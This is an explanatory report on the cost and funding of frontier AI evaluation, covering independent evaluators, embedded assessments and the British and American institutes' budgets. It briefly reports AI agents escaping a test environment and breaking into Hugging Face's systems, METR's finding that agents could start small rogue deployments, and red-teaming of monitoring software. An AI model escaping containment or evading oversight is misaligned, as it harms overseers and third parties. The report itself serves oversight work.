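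A human baseline or a grader costs the same whether a model took $1,000 or $100 million to train, so either one can easily cost more than training a small model.

The clearest example, from outside language models, is The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets for testing models that simulate natural processes. Training one such model takes 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and costs about $30. Researchers evaluate a new design by training it at five different settings on each dataset. The evaluation therefore takes 80 training runs and costs about $2,400, 80 times the cost of a single run.

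Frontier language models are far from this point. Even running everything on HAL eight times, across nine models, would cost $320,000, less than 0.1% of the estimated $390 million for GPT-4.5's final training run.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It compared models that offered the best score for their price on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering. Better algorithms contributed most to the fall, alongside cheaper hardware and competition.

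Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models were often larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the best model uses 100 times as many tokens, the test costs ten times as much.

Both trends are uncertain. For software engineering, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly change in price runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of about 47%. The rise at the frontier is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data include no models released in 2026. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the software benchmark, averaged across all models, had stayed roughly constant.

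Falling prices help evaluators who want to know whether a cheap model can now do what last year's best model did. Evaluators who test frontier models before release can't wait for prices to drop, and they also have to decide how much to spend on each task. Epoch AI limited spending to $300 per problem in its official run of the Erdős problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. The computing for all attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

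## What do AI developers and independent evaluators put into testing?

AI developers don't publish what they spend on testing their models. Independent evaluators are far smaller and somewhat more open about their finances. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, received about $17 million from one grant in 2024, and Epoch AI lists about $27 million in grants for 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each announced that they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, including evaluators who work inside Anthropic.

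### Counting tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced who ran the tests in 75 system cards and who funded those organisations. About 353 of the tests (68%) were internal, an average of nearly five per card. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per card, and the same outside evaluators appear on several developers' cards.

Outside evaluators' share of spending could be very different from their share of tests. One run of a cheap science benchmark costs about $13, while the human baseline for METR's RE-Bench took up to 568 hours of expert work, yet each could appear as one line in a system card. Outside evaluators would account for about 82% of spending if their average test cost ten times as much as the average internal one, and about 4% if it cost a tenth as much.

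The count also misses any tests that developers don't report, such as those they run on earlier checkpoints during training.

It is often hard to tell who is responsible for a test, because one organisation may write it and another may run it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of Anthropic's biological tests, names SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty beside particular tests. It also lists part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the research non-profit FutureHouse. Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, lists LAB-Bench among the benchmarks its grants supported. The British and American government institutes also used it to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A single LAB-Bench result can therefore depend on a donor's money, a non-profit's labour and a developer's computing,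 and counting tests doesn't show how the cost is divided among them.

A small set of donors, companies and governments funds outside tests. With so few evaluators, some concentration of funding would be expected by chance, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds significantly more than that. This suggests that one funder's change of plans could affect several evaluators at once. The paper covers only the funders that evaluators and donors disclose.

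### Developers' own testing

There appear to be no public figures for how many staff at any frontier developer mainly test models, how much computing their tests use, or what fees outside testers receive. Anthropic's published totals for personnel and computing cover the whole company. A developer that wanted to publish a figure for testing would have to decide what to include. For example, a weekly measurement of a model's coding ability is an evaluation, but the company may also need it to decide how to continue training.

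Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models with downloadable weights, it trained the models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could achieve with further training. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that this took infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment.

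The reviewers' recommendations led OpenAI to change the final training process. But OpenAI paid for the experiment, so no outside budget would show its cost. A developer has an interest in saying that outsiders can't do such work, although the claim is plausible for tests that require a lot of model training.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years on alignment research, a broader category than testing. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, later said the company hadn't kept the commitment. The Decoder reported that in 2024 Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures.

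The first version of the promise covers a fixed stock of computing, while the second could grow as the company buys more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training computing in 2024, so a 20% share would have been $1 billion in that year alone. OpenAI hasn't published accounts that would let outsiders check either version.

Both promises covered more than evaluation. Alignment research includes training models in new ways, and "safety measures" could include the filters that check users' messages. Only part of that work would count as evaluation under the rule given earlier in this report, so a developer could meet a 20% target and still spend very little on testing.

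Estimates of staff numbers have the same problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from a documentary, *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on AI safety. The article doesn't explain how either group was counted. METR alone names more than 30 staff, so a total below 200 would require a narrow definition of safety work. The figure also doesn't show how many of those people test models.

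### How independent evaluators pay for their work

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. METR is funded mostly by donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

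METR's other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees general-purpose AI. It does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers.

METR's website gives no annual budget, but its staff list allows a rough estimate. Assuming each of the 32 technical and operations staff costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay, taxes and overheads, the total is about $10 million to $16 million a year. Leaders, policy staff, contractors and computing would add to that. The $17 million grant would cover the 32 staff alone for between one and two years.

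METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an idea of what a team of this size can do. Between March and June, METR mainly worked on a report about the risk that AI agents inside the developers might act without permission. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it studied agents' abilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

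In the same four months, METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed developers' risk assessments, and released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests. At least one government unit uses Hawk, and each organisation that adopts it avoids some of the cost of building its own.

The grants of known size listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to about $10 million for 2025 and $26.7 million for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 98% of the 2026 total, including one grant of $22.7 million in October. A grant made in one year may pay for work over several years, so these totals are not annual budgets.

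Much of Epoch AI's work isn't evaluation either. One grant of $2.74 million pays for tracking data centres, and another of $600,000 pays for computing. Its test on the Erdős problems cost more than $220,000, over a third of the computing grant, so even a specialist with new funding can't afford many tests of this kind.

Unlike METR, Epoch AI does paid work for developers. It developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, but it doesn't list its prices. It also says it keeps editorial control over work it can publish. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

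| Kind of support | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | About $17 million from one grant in 2024; other gifts have no stated value | About $10 million in 2025 and $26.7 million in 2026 |
| Contracts | European AI Office, a small part of income | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, public bodies and investment firms; no prices |
| Investments | None listed | Semiconductor and AI shares |
| Help with computing | "Significant free tokens" from developers; no stated value | $600,000 grant, included in the 2026 donations |

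Other evaluators are less open about their spending. American charities have to file annual tax returns, which become public well after the year they cover. Privately owned companies such as Irregular generally don't have to publish accounts, even when outside investors or customers pay for much of their work.

OpenAI offers all the outside evaluators it works with payment in cash, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results. Its contracts call the evaluator a "supplier" and require OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes anything about an unreleased model. An evaluator that accepts cash may have a larger budget than one that relies on donations but still lack control over what it can publish.

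Developers also pay outsiders to build tests. Anthropic has a $5 million programme for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees receive money, model access and technical help, and publish evaluations that any developer can use. This report counts the programme as spending on evaluation, although the tests measure something quite different from a model's ability to attack a computer network.

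### The value of free model access

METR says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses the free tokens they provide. OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation. The two organisations therefore classify the same kind of help differently, and an evaluator can truthfully report receiving no money from developers while they cover part of its costs.

Evaluators seldom put a value on this help, but MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, does. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records that OpenAI donated access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex in March 2026, worth an estimated $120,000. MATS isn't an evaluator, and an evaluator that runs long agent tests would probably need far more access.

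By the earlier estimate, ten attempts at a task as long as AISI's cyber range would cost up to $16,000. An evaluator that ran 20 such tasks ten times each on one model from each of four developers would therefore need up to $1.3 million worth of tokens, around a tenth of the payroll estimated above for METR. If the developers supplied the tokens free, none of this cost would appear in the evaluator's spending.

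When a developer gives an evaluator free use of a model, the evaluator saves the list price, while the developer gives up only the cost of running its chips or the income from a customer who could have used them. An unreleased model has no list price. Anyone adding up spending on evaluation should count the computing once, at a stated price, whichever organisation pays for it.

Relying on free access also makes an evaluator's position less secure. METR can use a donor's grant to test whichever model it chooses, but it can use a company's free tokens only to test that company's model. If a developer withdrew its free tokens, the evaluator would have to pay for them or run fewer tests, and it couldn't simply buy access to a model that isn't on sale.

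### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators test a model through a remote connection. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

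The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They couldn't query the model involved. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

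On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture now owns, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review had already listed Faculty beside one of Anthropic's biological tests.

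According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion, or $200 million a year per company. That annual amount is about 12 times METR's entire share of the Audacious grant and would pay for 500 people at an assumed $400,000 each.

These figures are expectations, and "building capacity" could cover recruitment, training, software and computing as well as tests. Adding the two sums to get $2 billion could also count some money twice, because Accenture could use what Anthropic pays it to cover part of its own investment.

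Anthropic's arrangement with METR is smaller, but METR has more freedom. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

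The six METR evaluators embedded at Anthropic are nearly a fifth of the 32 technical and operations staff on METR's website. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Placing separate teams of six at four developers would take 24 people, most of METR's current technical staff.

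METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal goes too far. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, whose evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

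OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In October it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

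ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm is doing. Apollo is looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

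*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the length of two of these projects. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. The table covers the engagements whose team size is public, and its last column assumes full-time work.

| Start | Evaluator and developer | People | Time | Effort |
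|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | METR at Anthropic | 1 | Three weeks | 3 person-weeks |
| July 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 3 | Six days on site | Under 4 person-weeks on site |
| October 2026 | METR at Anthropic | 6 | Continuing | 6 person-weeks per week |
| November 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | About 104 person-weeks |

Apollo's project alone is about 15 times as large as the two earlier assessments combined, not counting any work those teams did off site. So embedded evaluation has grown quickly, though from a very small base.

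More working time doesn't guarantee assessors the access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

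### Who should pay

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, so the evaluator with by far the largest announced budget depends on the company it evaluates. Anthropic planned for METR to use METR's own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR has the most freedom to publish of the evaluators at Anthropic, and it depends on donors to fund its staff. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing for Apollo's and Transluce's tests.

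More than 100 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators, that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers, and that no payment should depend on the evaluators' findings. The last condition still allows developers to pay evaluators. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes.

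A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers who choose and pay their own evaluators can shop around, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Donations avoid that incentive, but they don't remove every doubt about independence. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

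The paper suggests a pooled fund. Developers would pay a mandatory fee, set by a rule, and a third party would manage the money. The fund would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. If the fund's managers also chose the evaluator, a developer couldn't reward a favourable report with more work. Governments could contribute too, but the paper recommends separating the people who provide the money from those who review the projects.

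Anthropic also says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Even a fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $19 million, more than METR's share of the Audacious grant.

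## What do government institutes have to spend?

Britain's AISI has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has between $10 million and $15 million, depending on whether a loan is included. Press reports give other figures for both institutes, because some cover more than one year and others are only proposals. Conversions here use the October 2026 rate of $1 to £0.7472 from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

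### Three British totals

AISI reported the £66 million figure, which covers one financial year (April to March in Britain). AISI also says it has "long-term resourcing commitments" but doesn't give an amount.

An opinion column in Mint in September 2026 mentioned the same annual budget of £66 million alongside £240 million that AISI "got from the British government in 2025". The £240 million is too large to be one year's spending. It is most likely AISI's share of the June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead. It would come to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four, and the annual budget lies between those figures.

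A New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026 gives a third figure, £360 million of government money, but no period for it. AISI was then about two and a half years old and, even at its current budget, would have spent only about £165 million, so the £360 million must include money for future years. If it includes the £240 million, the other £120 million would cover AISI's first two and a half years at roughly £50 million a year. That is plausible for an institute that was still hiring, but the article doesn't break the total down.

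The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. This must be separate from the £120 million left over from the earlier total, because the New York Times published that total five months before the announcement.

### The £120 million announced in October 2026

In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, HM Treasury promises AISI "an additional £120 million investment" for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The Chancellor, John Healey, included the same sum in his Budget the following week, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

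The £120 million is probably new money. The Treasury calls it "additional", and a Reuters report carried by CNA calls it "extra". techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that the Budget provides new money for AI security but "repackages existing money for quantum". techUK had lobbied for more AISI funding and was pleased to get it, but its remark about quantum computing suggests that it was watching for recycled money. These sources don't establish what the £120 million is additional to. If the government later cut the £66 million, some of the new money would only replace what was lost.

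The Treasury's line on AISI doesn't say how many years the money has to last. Elsewhere in the same announcement, research on jobs gets "£10 million per year", and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that £23 million for the AI Economics Institute is spread over three years. The length of the period makes a large difference to AISI's annual budget, assuming that the £66 million continues:

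| Years covered | Extra per year | New annual budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £120 million | £186 million | 182% |
| Three | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
| Four | £30 million | £96 million | 45% |
| Five | £24 million | £90 million | 36% |

The funding is unlikely to cover only a single year, because AISI would have to nearly triple its spending at once, and British governments usually settle research budgets for several years at a time. Three or four years is a reasonable guess, which would mean an annual budget of around £100 million.

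The money for AISI was part of a larger package, and most of the rest has little to do with evaluating frontier models. techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security, of which AISI gets 29%. Another £165 million goes to detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, and £130 million to cyber defence. Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is incident response rather than evaluation, although the investigations may reveal a lot about how models behave.

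OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in resources, mostly credits for using their models. That is more than the government's new money for AISI. But the laboratory will use the models to look for biological threats, so the credits don't count as spending on AI evaluation.

### How much of AISI's budget pays for testing

AISI says it has "100+ technical staff", while the New York Times article refers to "roughly 100 employees". AISI's number excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams, and AISI doesn't say how large they are. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical staff for the whole institute. If so, the full headcount is above 100, possibly well above.

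Technical salaries probably take up less than a third of the budget. According to the New York Times article, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff all earned that much, and pensions, taxes and other employment costs added 30%, they would cost about £19 million a year, or 29% of the £66 million budget. Most presumably earn less, so at least £47 million a year should be left for other staff, computing, contractors, studies with human participants and grants.

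AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, again without giving a period. £15 million would be 23% of the budget if spent in one year, or 8% a year if spread over three.

Adding up individual programmes gives a similar upper limit. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund run by AISI that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The Alignment Project, the grant programme described earlier, had £27 million by February 2026. If the two programmes are separate and AISI spent all £32 million over two years, grants would cost £16 million a year, or 24% of its budget. The true figure is lower because partners such as OpenAI supply part of the Alignment Project's money.

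This leaves between £50 million and £61 million a year for everything else, and only some of that is spent on testing. AISI's examples of its research areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Work on cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence consists largely of measuring what models can do or how well protections hold. Work on control (how to oversee AI systems that don't behave as intended) and societal resilience (how society can adapt) is mostly about solutions. Alignment work is a mixture of measurement and solutions.

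If the seven areas cost the same and only the first four of those named as measurement count as evaluation, AISI spends about £29 million to £35 million a year on evaluation, roughly half its budget. There is no evidence that the areas cost the same. The share would be higher if long cyber tests on the newest models cost much more than studies of societal resilience, as they may.

### What the American centre receives

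CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress sets NIST's funding for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. It passed the bill funding NIST for fiscal 2026 in January 2026.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the bill. NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, while "up to" $10 million is for the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less without breaking the instructions.

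The quoted wording doesn't make clear whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, treats it as part of the larger sum in a letter to the House Appropriations Committee that more than 20 other organisations signed. On that reading, NIST has at least $45 million for AI work outside the centre. Some of that work, such as research on how to measure AI systems, may help evaluators, but counting it all as testing of frontier models would make American spending on testing look several times larger than it is.

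The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. At $10 million a year, its funding from October 2023 to that point comes to about $26 million. Even if the centre had spent all of that on evaluations, the average would be less than $650,000 each. The true figure must be lower because the centre also does research and works on standards, although other agencies may have paid for some of the testing.

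*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, lists the centre's current funding as $11.0 million. The slides don't explain the extra $1 million, which may come from elsewhere in NIST's budget or reflect adjustments for pay. The difference hardly matters for most comparisons, but it affects how many times larger the British budget appears.

Transformer arrives at about $15 million by adding the $10 million from Congress to half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The $15 million is a better measure of what the centre can spend in 2026, but the increase isn't permanent. If the centre has to repay the loan from later appropriations, it will have less to spend in those years.

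Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That would put CAISI below about 37 people if AISI has 110, or below about 67 if AISI has 200. The lower figure fits CAISI's budget better. At an assumed $250,000 per person for pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If a quarter went on other costs, it would employ 30.

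### What it could receive

The White House asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal say the extra $17.0 million would help the centre lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyse the most advanced Chinese models. Some of the money is meant to promote American AI abroad rather than pay for evaluation.

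The request would increase the centre's budget but cut funding for the laboratory programmes of its parent, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding the centre, those programmes would lose about $132 million. The House's draft gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested. The slides don't show how much of that would go to the centre.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

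Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He told a hearing in July that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", and an earlier draft of his wider AI legislation would have authorised that amount. That is about £75 million, a little more than AISI gets now.

Accounts differ on why the bill doesn't include the $100 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed an amendment to add it, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer, apparently describing the same bill, reports that a procedural rule stopped attempts to add more money before they were formally introduced. The rule prevents new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. That ceiling was then $20 million, $8 million less than the White House had requested.

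Both explanations could be true, but Obernolte's matters more for estimating the cost of testing. Neither he nor his supporters appear to have published a calculation behind the $100 million. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress for an increase but doesn't name an amount. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also said the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" but didn't give a number at the hearing.

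More than a month after fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) still gave the centre's funding as $10 million a year. When Congress hasn't finished a spending bill by the start of the fiscal year, agencies usually continue at about the previous year's level, so a request for $28 million doesn't give the centre more to spend in the meantime.

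### What the budgets leave out

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through Britain's AI Research Resource and its programme to build some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Other researchers use these machines too, so the £1.5 billion can't simply be added to AISI's budget. AISI doesn't say how much of the computing it uses, but if the machines lost their value evenly over five years, a 1% share would be worth £3 million a year and a 10% share £30 million.

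This computing is less useful for testing the leading closed models than its price suggests, because evaluators normally have to run those models on computers that the developers control. AISI can use public machines for models with downloadable weights, for simulated networks and for its own experiments. Neither AISI's budget nor METR's includes the value of any free use of developers' models.

The institutes' accounts may also leave out some staff costs. AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, and if an agency lends someone and keeps paying them, the salary stays in that agency's budget. CAISI can draw on evaluators from other agencies, and its acting director also runs NIST, so the centre may not pay the director's salary.

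Lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department. Transformer mentions the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Such a move could give the centre access to much more expertise and computing power, even if its own budget stayed at $10 million.

### Six times or eight times the American budget?

Transformer says AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding. This matches the figures if the loan is counted, since AISI's £66 million ($88.3 million) is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan included.

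The Associated Press says the American budget is "about one-eighth" of the British one, but doesn't give the British figure it used. Dividing $88.3 million by the $10 million appropriation gives 8.8, which is closer to nine. There are at least two ways to get about eight, either by using NIST's $11.0 million for the American centre or by spreading AISI's £240 million over four years, which gives about $80 million a year to compare with the $10 million.

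Britain's AISI could spend about six times as much as CAISI in 2026, and its regular funding is about eight times as large. Both ratios could soon change. If AISI's extra £120 million lasts three years and CAISI stays at $10 million, AISI's budget will be about 14 times as large as CAISI's. If Congress grants CAISI the full $28 million, AISI's budget without the new money will be about three times as large.

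AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so it has up to twice as much money per employee. Part of this difference is probably grant money, which AISI passes to other researchers. Many technical jobs also pay less in Britain than in the United States, so AISI's budget in dollars may understate how many people it could hire.

The public record suggests that AISI also finds more vulnerabilities than the American centre. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several that AISI discovered and none from the American centre. But system cards are poor evidence of what a government body has found, especially one that does some of its testing in classified environments and has stopped publishing its assessments.

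Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have roughly $100 million a year between them, but total government funding worldwide is higher. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to the New York Times article, and the European AI Office pays METR for advice. AISI may account for much of the total, since the article describes it as one of the largest and best-funded government bodies of its kind.

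The table gives the British and American figures. The staff estimate for CAISI and the evaluation share for AISI come from the rough calculations above.

| Institute and source of money | Budget | Period | Staff | Share spent on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, regular funding | £66 million ($88 million) | Each financial year | More than 100 technical staff; others unknown | Unknown, perhaps half |
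| AISI, money announced in October 2026 | £120 million ($161 million) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISSI, appropriation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Perhaps 30 | Unknown |
| CAISSI, appropriation and loan | About $15 million | 2026 | Perhaps 30 | Unknown |
| CAISSI, White House request | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISSI, H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Each year, if Congress appropriates it | Unknown | Unknown |
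| CAISSI, Obernolte's estimate of its needs | About $100 million | Each year | Unknown | Unknown |

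## How does the total for evaluation compare with spending on development?

Independent evaluators and the British and American institutes probably spend between $70 million and $240 million a year on testing. That is roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of what four leading developers spend on research and training. Adding the developers' own testing raises the share to perhaps 0.6% to 2%, but that estimate depends on a guess about how many testers they employ.

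### Outside evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as the work of a few private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as AISI and CAISI. The 2026 total below covers those six organizations plus Epoch AI and Transluce.

The British science department, which runs AISI, allotted it £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). AISI's planned budget for the current year is £60 million (about $80 million), and the £240 million mentioned in the press covers four years. The total excludes the extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October, because AISI will probably spend nearly all of it after 2026.

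The high total includes AISI's whole budget. The low total includes £25 million ($34 million) of it, which is four-sevenths of what remains after subtracting £16 million for grants. The four-sevenths share comes from the earlier rough division of AISI's research areas.

The low figure for METR is the $10 million payroll estimate, and the high figure of $20 million also allows for leaders, contractors and computing. Epoch AI's 2026 grants are included only in the high total because much of that money pays for work other than evaluation.

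Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Transluce don't appear to have published current budgets. In 2025 Apollo had about 19 staff and Transluce about 15. The low total assumes that each of the four has 15 people, at $300,000 per person per year, and the high total assumes 50 people at $500,000. This estimate is the weakest part of the sum, and it makes up about two-fifths of the high total.

| Body | Low | High |
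|---|---|---|
| AISI | $34 million | $80 million |
| CAISI | $10 million | $15 million |
| METR | $10 million | $20 million |
| Epoch AI | $0 | $27 million |
| Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Transluce | $18 million | $100 million |
| **Total** | **$72 million** | **$242 million** |

The totals leave out free model access, smaller evaluators and other countries' institutes. They also leave out the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation. If both companies spent that much in 2027 and none of the money overlapped, they would add $400 million, more than everything in the table.

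### Developers' own testing

Any wider total depends on an assumption about developers' own spending. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, has a method that can be adapted. It estimates what companies contribute to safety research by multiplying the size of their safety teams by typical pay, then roughly doubling the result to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two non-profits' tax returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times.

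Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each employ between 50 and 200 people who mainly test models. At Anthropic that would be about 1% to 4% of the staff. Suppose also that each tester costs $1 million a year in pay, including shares. Anthropic's personnel costs for the first nine months of 2026 work out at about $1.2 million a year per employee, even if it had its September headcount all along. Then:

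> low: 4 developers × 50 testers × $1 million × 2 = $400 million
>
> high: 4 developers × 200 testers × $1 million × 2 = $1.6 billion

Adding outside evaluation gives a wider total of $472 million to $1.84 billion.

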